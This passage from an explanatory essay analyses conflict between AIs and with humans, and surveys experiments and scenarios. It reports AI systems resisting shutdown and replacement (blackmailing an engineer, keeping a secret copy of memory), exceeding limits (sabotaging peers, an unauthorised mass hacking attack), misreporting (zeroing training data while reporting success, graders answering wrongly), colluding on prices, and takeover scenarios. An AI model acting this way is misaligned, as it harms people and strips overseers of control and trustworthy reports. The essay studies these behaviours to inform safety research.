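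Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent this kind of shift in power. Goldstein thinks AIs and humans are especially likely to face the problem because AI abilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps, leaving little time to renegotiate. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little more dangerous, and an AI that accepted an off switch would be easier to defeat.

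Power could shift either way between two AIs. If both improved at the same speed, the balance might hardly change, but a new training run for only one of them could be enough to start a war. They could try to prevent this by exchanging upgrades, or by building the joint successor that Ruthenis describes, which would permanently fix their shares of power. People have no comparable way to keep up with AIs, so they would expect their position to get worse. That would give them a reason to shut an AI down early, and the AI a reason to act first.

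An AI that could bind itself to a promise might reassure a declining rival, but Hammond and colleagues warn that the same ability makes threats more convincing. If two AIs with even odds of winning a war each bind themselves in advance to accept no less than 55% of what is in dispute, war is certain, even though an equal split would have suited both. AIs might even race to commit themselves first. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were killed. Such a system is both credible and frightening because people have little chance to stop it once it starts.

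When two sides can't negotiate, they may still settle on a limit that stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. People asked to choose the same positive whole number without talking to each other tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons can work the same way. Each side stops there because it expects the other to.

Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and its enemy gets 0.3. A side therefore gains from limiting the war only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. Armies can encourage restraint by sparing each other's civilians and cities. But an AI may have no civilians or cities, and its computers may be inside a human city, so people would have little to spare in return.

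Two AIs would have more in common. Both would depend on data centres and probably have backup copies, so they might agree to leave each other's backups alone. This could limit a war between them without protecting any people. An attack on a power station, for example, might follow the AIs' rules but still cut power to a hospital. Goldstein mentions physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for nuclear war, in which each side would publish a "price list" stating how it would retaliate for each possible attack. People could similarly threaten to destroy a particular cluster of computers for each city an AI attacked. But this would deter an AI only if people could destroy the computers and the AI could not easily move elsewhere.

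### Which deal is more likely?

Two very advanced AIs seem more likely to make a deal with each other than with humans. They could negotiate faster, might verify more of what they told each other, and would have more obvious ways to limit a fight. But this isn't certain, because secret abilities and uneven upgrades could still lead them to war. For now, people own the computers that AIs run on and have courts that enforce agreements, so an AI might have better reason to rely on a deal with its developer than with another AI.

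Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that research on preventing conflict between advanced AIs can help only under several conditions. The bargaining model suggests why. AIs that could already verify each other's strength and promises could avoid many wars without this research. Better verification tools would matter most for AIs that wanted a deal but couldn't trust it, and would do little to restrain an AI that valued the other side's destruction for its own sake.

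AIs could also form an alliance without attacking people. Suppose two allied AIs would have a 95 per cent chance of defeating humanity in a war that destroyed 5 per cent of all resources. If they fought, the AIs could expect to end up with about 90 per cent of the original resources on average, and humanity with about 5 per cent, so both sides would do better with a settlement that left people between roughly 5 and 10 per cent. The alliance would make people's bargaining position much worse, but they could still negotiate for a share within that range.

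That would change if the AIs became strong enough to win while losing almost nothing. For this reason, Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He compares a much larger gap in power to the one between people and the ants they step on. Anything people kept would then depend on the AIs' goals or on the rules the AIs followed among themselves.

### Could the AIs' own laws protect people?

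The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about those rules. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he argues that people should worry less about whether robots share their values than about whether both sides accept a common law for settling disputes. He compares living among far more capable robots to living in a country chosen for retirement. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that humans have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with people very different from themselves.

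AIs with conflicting goals would need some kind of law to protect themselves from each other. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's post on *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson hopes they would "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people. If the economy grew enormously, even a tiny share of it could then give people a comfortable retirement.

In an online debate about AI takeover, one participant explains why AIs might want to keep people under the same laws as themselves. Societies don't usually seize the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they would be next. AIs also become obsolete, so they might worry about what newer AIs would do to them. If ten equal AIs owned 99 per cent of the world's wealth and people owned the rest, seizing people's share would raise each AI's holding from 9.9 to 10 per cent. An AI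 should oppose the seizure if it thought this would add more than a 1 per cent chance of later losing everything it owned.

But AIs could obey the law among themselves and exclude people from it. Human societies have often done this, for example by protecting slave owners' property while denying slaves any rights. Another participant in the debate imagines AIs that respect each other's rights and care about people no more than people care about flies.

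*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains that law stays in force because, when a strong party tries to dominate a weak one, an even stronger majority stops it. This protects people only as long as that majority, counted by power, does not decide to crush them. The essay asks whether human societies remain stable for reasons that would apply to any group of agents, or because of human traits such as empathy and conformism. If the stability depends on human traits, the protection might not carry over to AIs.

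Schelling's idea of focal points makes exclusion look more likely. AIs would worry less about setting a precedent if they could draw a clear line around the victims, and the line between humans and AIs is very clear. Each AI could vote to take people's property without much fear of being next. The line would be less clear if people and AIs owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same contracts, because a court could not easily cancel one group's claims without casting doubt on the other's. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights so that they would have more to gain from peaceful trade with people. These rights might also make human property harder to single out.

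Even a law that protected people's property might not leave them free to build new AIs. Every AI in power would have reason to fear a new rival, so the AIs might readily agree to let people keep their homes and pensions but ban them from AI research.

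## How do today's AI agents treat one another when their goals collide?

Most predictions of war or alliance between AIs concern systems far more capable than today's. But companies already run many AI agents side by side. These are language models that can use tools, such as email or a command line, to work through long tasks with little supervision. Researchers can give several agents conflicting tasks, or tell an agent that another system will replace it, and record what the agents do. The stakes in these experiments are small, but the results give some idea of how conflicts between AIs start and whom the agents act against.

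### Three copies and one program

Anthropic ran an experiment with three copies of one model, based on behavior it had seen in its Claude models during real use. Each copy had its own virtual computer, and all three had to translate the same program, stored on a fourth, into languages such as Rust, Go and TypeScript. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested.

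Each copy at first noticed the others only as unexplained interference, and soon responded with sabotage. The copies locked each other's accounts, left programs running that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their own programs as something harmless or as another agent's. They needed control of the fourth computer to finish the task, so this was power-seeking on a very small scale.

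Anthropic counted an episode as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to carry on, and by truce if all three agreed on a settlement. Copies of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved.

Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview often locked other agents out before resolving a conflict. In some episodes that ended in a truce, one agent first won by force, then undid what it had done and made peace. The losers regained access only because the winner chose to restore it. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

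The fighting usually stopped when the agents worked out that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. Some then wrote apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. Anthropic blames the poor record of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents wanted. These fights resemble the wars that Goldstein traces to private information, except that the agents misjudged each other's motives rather than each other's strength. Telling them about each other at the start might have prevented many of the fights, but it would not have removed the conflict, because the copies still had incompatible instructions for the same program.

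One copy of Mythos Preview considered taking away the other two accounts' access, and noted that this would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It seems not to have known whether people were behind the accounts. An agent that can't tell whether it is facing AIs or people can't choose to act mainly against either.

### Settling it with a contest

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 proposed a tournament to compare how well the program performed in each language, with the winner taking over the code. The agent working in Rust expected to win. In its reasoning, it described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that favoured it. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up their claims.

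Programs written in Rust usually run fast, so a performance test favored the agent that proposed it. The agent had chosen the rules with the result in mind, though they looked neutral enough for the others to accept. A test of how easily the company's own programmers could maintain the code might have had a different winner.

The losers kept their side of the bargain although nobody enforced it, which is some evidence that AIs with conflicting goals can make lasting deals. But the losers were copies of the winner, and losing meant only failing a programming task. They also abandoned their users' instructions. In other truces, the agents asked a person to choose the language, which would have been safer here too.

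### When all the agents can gain

Agents with separate goals cooperate quickly when it benefits them. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. The game follows Joseph Bertrand's economic model, in which buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competing sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

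A hypothetical example shows why an agreement like this can hold. Suppose five agents pay 10 for each item and sell to 100 customers at 14. Each agent serves 20 customers and earns 80 a round. An agent that cut its price to 13.99 would win all 100 customers and earn 399, but the others would then cut their prices too, and profits would fall to almost nothing. Keeping the price at 14 for five rounds would earn each agent 400, so undercutting is more profitable only if fewer than five rounds remain.

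Even after Anthropic removed the private channel and every other means of direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public price list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't give the price they settled on. Without that price, readers can't tell whether the agents were colluding or competing, because sellers in a price war also end up charging the same amount, only much closer to cost.

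Anthropic thinks agents collude easily in part because they are so alike. Copies of one model with similar information tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began a software project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the work the same name.

Agents can act alike without cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all adopted the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time, which cut everyone's rewards. This counts somewhat against Ruthenis's argument that AIs that reason similarly could rely on each other to cooperate, although he was writing about superintelligences.

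Competition for a scarce resource can also go badly without any hostility. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number. With no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Each agent had a reason to ask more often than the rest, so the queue became almost useless to all of them. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents could agree on rules might help, depending on the agents' instructions and how readily the model collaborates.

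Some agents avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often worked on the same files, made conflicting changes, and abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had few such conflicts, mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work. Agents can't work separately when they need the same thing, as the three copies did.

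Agents that cooperate also have to decide whom to believe. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could have found out by comparing the reports. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. If these results carry over to bargaining, a dishonest AI could exploit many of today's agents quite easily.

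In July 2026, a much larger group of agents joined forces to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its August *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages on a board they had no permission to use, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. According to the online study *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, they also took unauthorised actions to help each other.

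The incident shows that agents can organise on a large scale without permission, including against people outside the company running them. It doesn't show that rival AIs would do the same, because all the agents belonged to one developer and seem to have had much the same goal. The copies of Claude that fought over a program also shared a developer, but their instructions conflicted. In these cases, having compatible tasks seems to have mattered more than sharing a developer.

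### Facing a replacement

The system about to replace an AI is among its most direct rivals. In 2025, Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 had access to a company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

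The model threatened the engineer, not the AI system replacing it, but the emails only contained information it could use against the engineer. We can therefore infer little about which of them it would have acted against if it could have reached both. The threat does fit the argument that a conflict between AIs can turn into a conflict with people, because people decide which system runs.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios where companies gave them harmless business goals, according to Anthropic's highlights, reposted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. Some models then faced replacement by an updated version, and others faced a change in company plans that conflicted with their goal. Models from every developer acted maliciously in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

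A model that blackmails someone in these tests might be protecting either itself or the goal it was given. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) favours the second reading, and treats the blackmail as a choice between preserving a goal, such as "serving American interests", and avoiding a harm. A model that cared only about the goal would have no reason to fight a successor that shared it. The paper also separates the choice from the story around it by comparing a bare two-option question with scenarios that add fiction, tools and missing information. This matters because a dramatic plot may lead a model to act as a character in it would.

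Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reflected its awareness of being tested, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on models recognising the test.

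None of the four main cases that Lynch and colleagues report involves replacement by another AI, but a smaller one involves shutdown, with no rival AI present. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been instructed to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to wind up its work, it copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make their own copies. The operator told it to remove them. It took down the visible request but disobeyed the operator by keeping a secret copy elsewhere.

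Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models' attitudes to a successor more directly. They gave 23 models 1,000 pairs of test scores, in which a new system was up to 5 percentage points better on average than the one in use. Each model judged every case twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when in the old system's role, but replacing it when in the new system's role.

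Thirteen of the 23 models judged inconsistently in more than 40 per cent of cases, depending on whether they played the old system or its replacement. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4. As the old system, models made up costs of switching, then dismissed those costs when they changed roles. They did this most when the new system was less than 2 points better, a gap small enough that someone might reasonably doubt the upgrade was worth the trouble. When Migliarini and colleagues asked the same models to judge as outsiders, they mostly gave the same answers as they had when playing the replacement, so the bias came mainly from models resisting replacement when they played the old system.

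Migliarini and colleagues also added a sentence to the instructions of two versions of Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version reasons at length before it answers.

| Added to the instructions | Inconsistent answers, standard version | Inconsistent answers, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The company will also ask "the competitor" and compare answers | 81.4% | 38.9% |
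| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Mentioning a competitor made both versions slightly more biased, and calling the new system a further-trained version of the old one made them less biased. But the evidence that the word "competitor" had an effect is weak, because the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between repeated runs and the word added only 6.

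The pattern was clearer when models judged real, named systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89 per cent of the time, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent of the time, even though the Claude model scored higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also preferred its own successor to outsiders. If these preferences affected how agents acted, another developer's system would be more of a rival to them than their own next version. But Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether the preference comes from deliberate tuning or from what the models learned about product families during training.

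Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted nearly any replacement, including some with worse scores. Its low rate of inconsistency may therefore reflect a tendency to accept replacements more than it reflects good judgement.

These models all gave advice but had no power to act on it. They may also have been playing a role, as a lawyer argues for any client. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure doesn't reveal motives. They also mention the criticism that agents in earlier work that seemed to resist shutdown may just have had conflicting instructions.

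### Taking another AI's side

An alliance of AIs against humans would be easier to form if AIs generally preferred each other to people. Lynch and colleagues describe a model that acted against the people in charge to protect another model. In a fictional project at Google DeepMind, researchers planned to alter a model in a way that Gemini 3.1 Pro believed would stop that model from withdrawing consent to further training. Gemini objected, but the project leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced the training data for the change with zeros, so that the training altered nothing, and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked precise questions.

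Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Only one of the other 11 models intervened secretly, in one of its 20 runs. Several often intervened openly, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios likely to produce bad behaviour and refined this one partly against Gemini, so the figures don't fairly rank the models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

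Claude models protected other AIs' behaviour in another way. Lynch and colleagues had them grade 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The graders were asked whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the right answer was always no. When Mythos Preview read that developers would use any "no" to train future models not to refuse, it answered wrongly 86 per cent of the time. Its error rate fell to 17 per cent when it read instead that developers would train against any "yes".

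Clearer definitions cut Mythos Preview's errors to about 7 per cent, although it often refused to answer. Claude graders still gave some wrong answers when they had an explicit option to decline. These errors are a serious problem for anyone who uses one AI to check another, but they aren't simple loyalty between AIs. In eight of the 18 records, Sonnet 4.6 had refused to help with the surveillance of citizens, so a grader that protected those refusals might have been trying to protect people.

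Models from other developers had much lower error rates, between 1 and 14 per cent. They may have been less loyal to a Claude model, or just less attached to the values it was defending. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Repeating the experiment with records of another developer's model refusing on the same grounds would help.

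In 2026, Potter and colleagues studied how individual agents protect one another, which they called "peer preservation". *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeats part of their work with five models. In one task, an agent grades another agent's work, knowing that a low score will lead to a shutdown. In others, it can change the settings that trigger the shutdown, or copy the other agent's files to a safe server. The agent also has a record of how well the two have worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

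The replication confirmed that agents sometimes disobey instructions in order to protect another agent, and in most tasks they did so more often for agents that had worked well with them. The size of the effect was much less certain. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect others more and GPT-5.2 protect them less.

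The repeat also tested whether AIs side with each other. It replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across the four models tested, the agents protected humans and AIs about equally, so they don't seem to protect colleagues out of a special loyalty to AIs. But with 50 runs for each version of a task, a single comparison could easily miss a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

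Laurito (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that language models favour text written by language models. According to Çelebi (2025), in *New research finds AI prefers content from other AIs*, the researchers borrowed the idea from experiments on employment discrimination. They tested whether having a human or AI author affected a model's choices when nothing openly identified the author.

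A model that appears to prefer AI writing could be responding to its own style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, study this possibility in hiring, where applicants may use a language model to write a CV and employers may use one to read it. A model that prefers its own style might mark down text from another developer's AI as well as from a person. To find out whether models favour AIs in general, researchers need to compare how a model rates its own writing, another AI's and a human's.

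Even a general preference for AI writing would be poor evidence of an alliance between AIs. When a model chooses an AI-written CV, the job goes to a human applicant, and the AI that wrote it gains nothing.

### Testing the choice between AIs and people

None of these experiments shows whether agents would rather act against other AIs or against people, because none made both equally available as targets. The three copies of Claude on the shared computer could fight only each other, while Claude Opus 4 could threaten only an engineer. The models that judged their own replacement could recommend against the new system but could not stop anyone from installing it.

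With only a small change to Anthropic's experiment, researchers could test whether an agent treats AI rivals differently from human ones. They could tell the agent that one of the other accounts belonged to a person and another to an AI, and swap the labels between episodes. If both accounts got in the agent's way equally often and were equally easy to lock out, any difference in how it treated them would come from the labels. If the agent locked out about half of its opponents, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take roughly 400 episodes of each kind, more than three times as many as Anthropic ran with each model.

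An agent might spare the person simply because its developer trained it to be considerate towards people, or because it suspected a test. Researchers could check for this by leaving clues to who owned each account instead of stating it. The copies of Mythos 5 may have made peace so often because each was dealing with a copy of itself, so researchers could also use agents from different developers.

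A harder problem is that somebody else chose the tasks or roles of the agents in all these experiments. An agent that loses a contest over a programming language can stop and ask its user what to do. An AI with a lasting goal of its own might have no user whose decision it would accept, and it might lose everything it wanted by giving way. The truces Anthropic reported are therefore better evidence about how agents behave when doing assigned work than about the contests that Bostrom or Ruthenis describe.

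## What happens to people caught between competing AIs?

When copies of Claude fought over a shared computer, the people they worked for lost little more than a finished program. Rival AIs that ran power grids, companies or armies could do far more harm to people whom neither side saw as a competitor. Those people could be bystanders, pawns, or hostages whom one AI threatens in order to pressure another that values them. They could also be displaced, losing control and income because competition pushes owners to hand decisions and resources to AIs.

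### Damage to what everyone shares

Malicious programs competed for control of other people's computers long before AI agents existed. In August 2003, a worm named Blaster copied itself from computer to computer through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A second worm, Welchia, appeared a week later, according to a chronology from NANOG, a group of North American network operators. Welchia deleted Blaster, then tried to download and install Microsoft's fix for the flaw, as the security company Symantec explained in Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*. People at first thought Welchia was a good worm, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*.

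But Welchia looked for more computers by sending a short message, or ping, to one address after another. It concentrated on the block of about 65,000 addresses around its host computer and on three neighbouring blocks. If 1,000 infected computers in one company each pinged every address in their own block once, they would send about 65 million pings, mostly across the company's own network. Rowe (2003) told a mailing list for university security staff that the pings had effectively stopped all traffic at Oakland University, though a power cut had added to the trouble. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, passed on a report that three quarters of the US Navy and Marine Corps network was unusable, and thought this should end the debate about whether "defensive worms" were a good idea.

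The Mirai malware, which appeared in 2016, got into internet-connected cameras and routers by trying common factory passwords. It then shut down other malware it found there and closed the remote login channels that rivals could have used to get in, so that its operators could keep the devices for themselves. The devices usually went on working, so their owners had little reason to notice.

In October 2016, someone used devices infected with the Mirai malware to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit. Researchers who studied the attack commands thought the attacker was probably targeting gaming services. If they were right, the people who lost access to Twitter had no connection with the attacker or the intended victim.

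Neither program had goals of its own, so these cases aren't evidence of whether AIs would choose to fight. They do show that a fight over computers can hurt bystanders, even careful ones. Welchia's traffic could cut off an office that had repaired every one of its machines. A capable AI might notice that it was bringing down a network and slow down, but only if it had some reason to care about the damage.

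An AI that attacks a rival's electricity supply could also cut off people who share it. Suppose a region uses 100 units of power, of which people use 80 and an AI's data centre uses 20. A rival AI wants to halve the data centre's supply but can attack only the power stations that serve everyone. If the grid operator spreads shortages evenly, the rival has to destroy half the region's supply, so people lose 40 units and the data centre loses 10. If the operator cuts off data centres first, the rival has to destroy only 10 units, and people lose nothing. The operator's rules for sharing out a shortage could therefore matter to people as much as the AIs' intentions do.

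*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, imagines an extreme case. An American AI takes control of the country's defences in 2030, and within 12 hours a Chinese AI decides that the American one is a threat and attacks. The two destroy each other, and almost all advanced technology stops working, although neither AI can harm people directly. Such a complete collapse seems unlikely, because plenty of machines have no network connection. But as in the story, a rule against attacking people would not protect the technology they depend on.

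### Losing control without a fight

Rival AIs could also crowd people out just by competing in business. Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several versions of this scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it do most of their work. Companies that automate less fall behind, while the most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

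People benefit at first because goods become very cheap, which also makes it hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. The companies trade too fast for banks, so they switch to digital currencies that regulators can't track. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

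In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with loose regulations boom until stricter countries relax theirs. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. He compares it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Similarly, shutting down one company's AI would only let another company take its place. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each AI.

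A critic in the comments on the post asks why an AI that was faithful to a company's shareholders would stop serving them. The critic argues that it could invest as efficiently as its competitors and still spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as electricity.

A company that spends part of its income on people grows more slowly than a competitor that reinvests everything, and the size of the gap depends on the share it spends. If the competitor grows by 10 per cent a year, a company that spends 1 per cent of its income on people grows by 9.9 per cent, and after a century the competitor is only about a tenth larger. A company that spends 20 per cent grows by 8 per cent, and the competitor ends up more than six times as large. The critic thinks that supporting people would take only a tiny share of income. Critch agrees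 about the long run but expects the burden to matter early on, while the race is close. He adds that a board under pressure might tell its AI to act so quickly that it couldn't consult anyone, so the AI could follow its instructions and still make many decisions that the board regretted.

The critic's objection works well for shareholders but much less well for people who own no shares and live on their wages. A company's AI could be perfectly loyal to the company's owners without owing these workers anything. *Keep The Future Human* raises the related question of what would happen if most workers had nothing of significant economic value to offer.

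In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the more general argument that AIs are subject to natural selection. Natural selection requires variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AIs meet these conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on those that did well, and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that take over more work, need less supervision and put their own spread first, even if no AI plans this.

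But people do much of the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones that suited them, and customers might choose AIs the same way. In the comments on Ruthenis's *"Humanity vs. AGI" Will Never Look Like "Humanity vs. AGI" to Humanity* (2023), one reader asks why people would put up with AIs that visibly gathered money and power for themselves, when they could train competitors that didn't "take a cut". Another answers that nobody will manage to build a perfectly faithful AI, and people will accept slightly unfaithful ones because they are so useful.

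The two also disagree about whether the losses would keep growing. The first expects roughly a one-time loss, while the second expects people to keep losing control. If people lost 10 per cent of their control once, they would permanently keep the other 90 per cent. If they lost 1 per cent of what remained every year, they would have about 37 per cent after a century and 13 per cent after two.

Customers can choose between AIs based only on the differences they can see. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario about several companies racing to build powerful AIs, a hospital network asks an AI to update the software that dispenses its medicines. To make the program faster, the AI removes a safety check that rarely does anything. It knows that this could lead to overdoses but doesn't mention it, and four patients die. Before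 the deaths, the hospitals would have seen only that this AI wrote faster software than its competitors. Competition among AIs would probably eliminate faults that customers notice quickly, but it could reward an AI for hiding the others.

### Fighting on an AI's side

An AI that needs more than money might recruit people. Ruthenis argues that a conflict with a powerful AI would look to the people involved like an ordinary argument between parties or countries, never like a war between humanity and a machine. The AI would always have a respectable reason for its actions and would remain useful to someone. It could make itself attractive to a political movement, a section of the population or an industry. Ruthenis thinks about half of American politicians would take its side if its existence became a major political issue. It could also advise dictators or terrorist groups in return for favours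 or a safe place to run.

One reader of an argument about a single AI objects that a really capable AI wouldn't bother recruiting people, because it would be quicker to poison the air or build an army of drones. This objection is weaker when there are several AIs. An AI that could easily defeat people might not be able to defeat a rival of its own strength, and human helpers could decide which one wins. Voters could ban the rival's products, soldiers could guard their AI's data centres or bomb the rival's, workers could build machines for the AI they support, and informants inside the rival's company could report its plans.

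People might even help an AI they distrust. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its own AI is misaligned, which would cause 100 units of damage. It also thinks that if it shuts the AI down, there is a 60 per cent chance that another country's AI will dominate it, which would cause 70 units of damage. If we ignore any danger from the foreign AI while the government's own is running, the expected loss is 30 from keeping its AI and 42 from shutting it down, so the government keeps it. If a treaty cut the chance of foreign domination to 20 per cent, the expected loss from shutting the AI down would fall to 14, and the government would do better to shut it down.

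A misaligned AI in this position only has to seem less frightening than its rival, even if nobody trusts it, and each AI can point to the other as the greater threat. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, researchers at a leading American company find signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against them, while a Chinese company is two months behind. A committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because stopping could give China the lead.

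In that version of the story, both countries have built enormous arsenals by 2029. Their AIs help them negotiate an apparent peace agreement that is really a bargain between the two AIs. The agreement puts in charge a new joint AI that inherits the aims of both. People had been useful while the AIs were rivals, because they supplied the factories and armies that gave each AI its bargaining power. In 2030, when the robot economy no longer needs people and is running out of room, the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

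The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario has a clearer case of people working for an AI without knowing it. Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down and wants a copy of itself to survive in China. It is in charge of much of the company's security, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it. The hackers believe they are serving their country. Once in China, Agent-4 joins forces with the AI running the rival company. When the US government later orders Agent-4's shutdown, its new ally encourages Chinese experts to suspect that the Americans called Agent-4 misaligned only because it wouldn't support their bid for world domination.

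This alliance leads to a less terrible settlement. According to a reader's comment, a treaty limits Agent-4 to 25 per cent of the resources of space and its Chinese partner to 50 per cent, which leaves a quarter for people. Both scenarios are invented, so neither is evidence of how likely a massacre or a settlement is. They differ partly in who has power when the AIs make their deal. In the later story, an American AI that seems more trustworthy is still running, and the government has given it most of the leading company's computers.

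### When an AI cares about people

An AI that shares human values could endanger people by giving its rivals a reason to threaten those they would otherwise ignore. Suppose AI A values the survival of a city at 50 units, and AI B threatens to destroy the city unless A hands over computers worth 10 units. A does better to hand them over if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that B will carry out the threat. If A did not value the city, it would refuse, so B would have no reason to make the threat.

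Once A had refused B's demand, destroying the city would probably leave B worse off. B might still do it if it had committed in advance to carrying out the threat, or to make its later threats credible to other AIs. A could protect the city by committing never to give in, but only if B learned of this before making its own commitment.

Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses one way to make such threats less harmful. Developers could give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that people don't share. For example, A might care as much about a particular worthless metal ball as about the city. B could then threaten the ball instead, and if the negotiations failed, nobody would die. This works only if B believes that A cares about the ball and finds the ball no harder to threaten than the city. A would still lose its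 computers whenever it gave in.

In 1519, the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés took the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. For several months, a few hundred Spaniards lived safely among a much larger population because Moctezuma's subjects still obeyed him. After the Spaniards massacred people at a festival in 1520, the Aztecs rose against them and turned to a new leader. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fled with heavy losses. Holding him had protected them only as long as his people put his safety and his orders first. An AI might likewise abandon people held hostage by a rival once the rival's demands became too great.

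### The local allies of invaders

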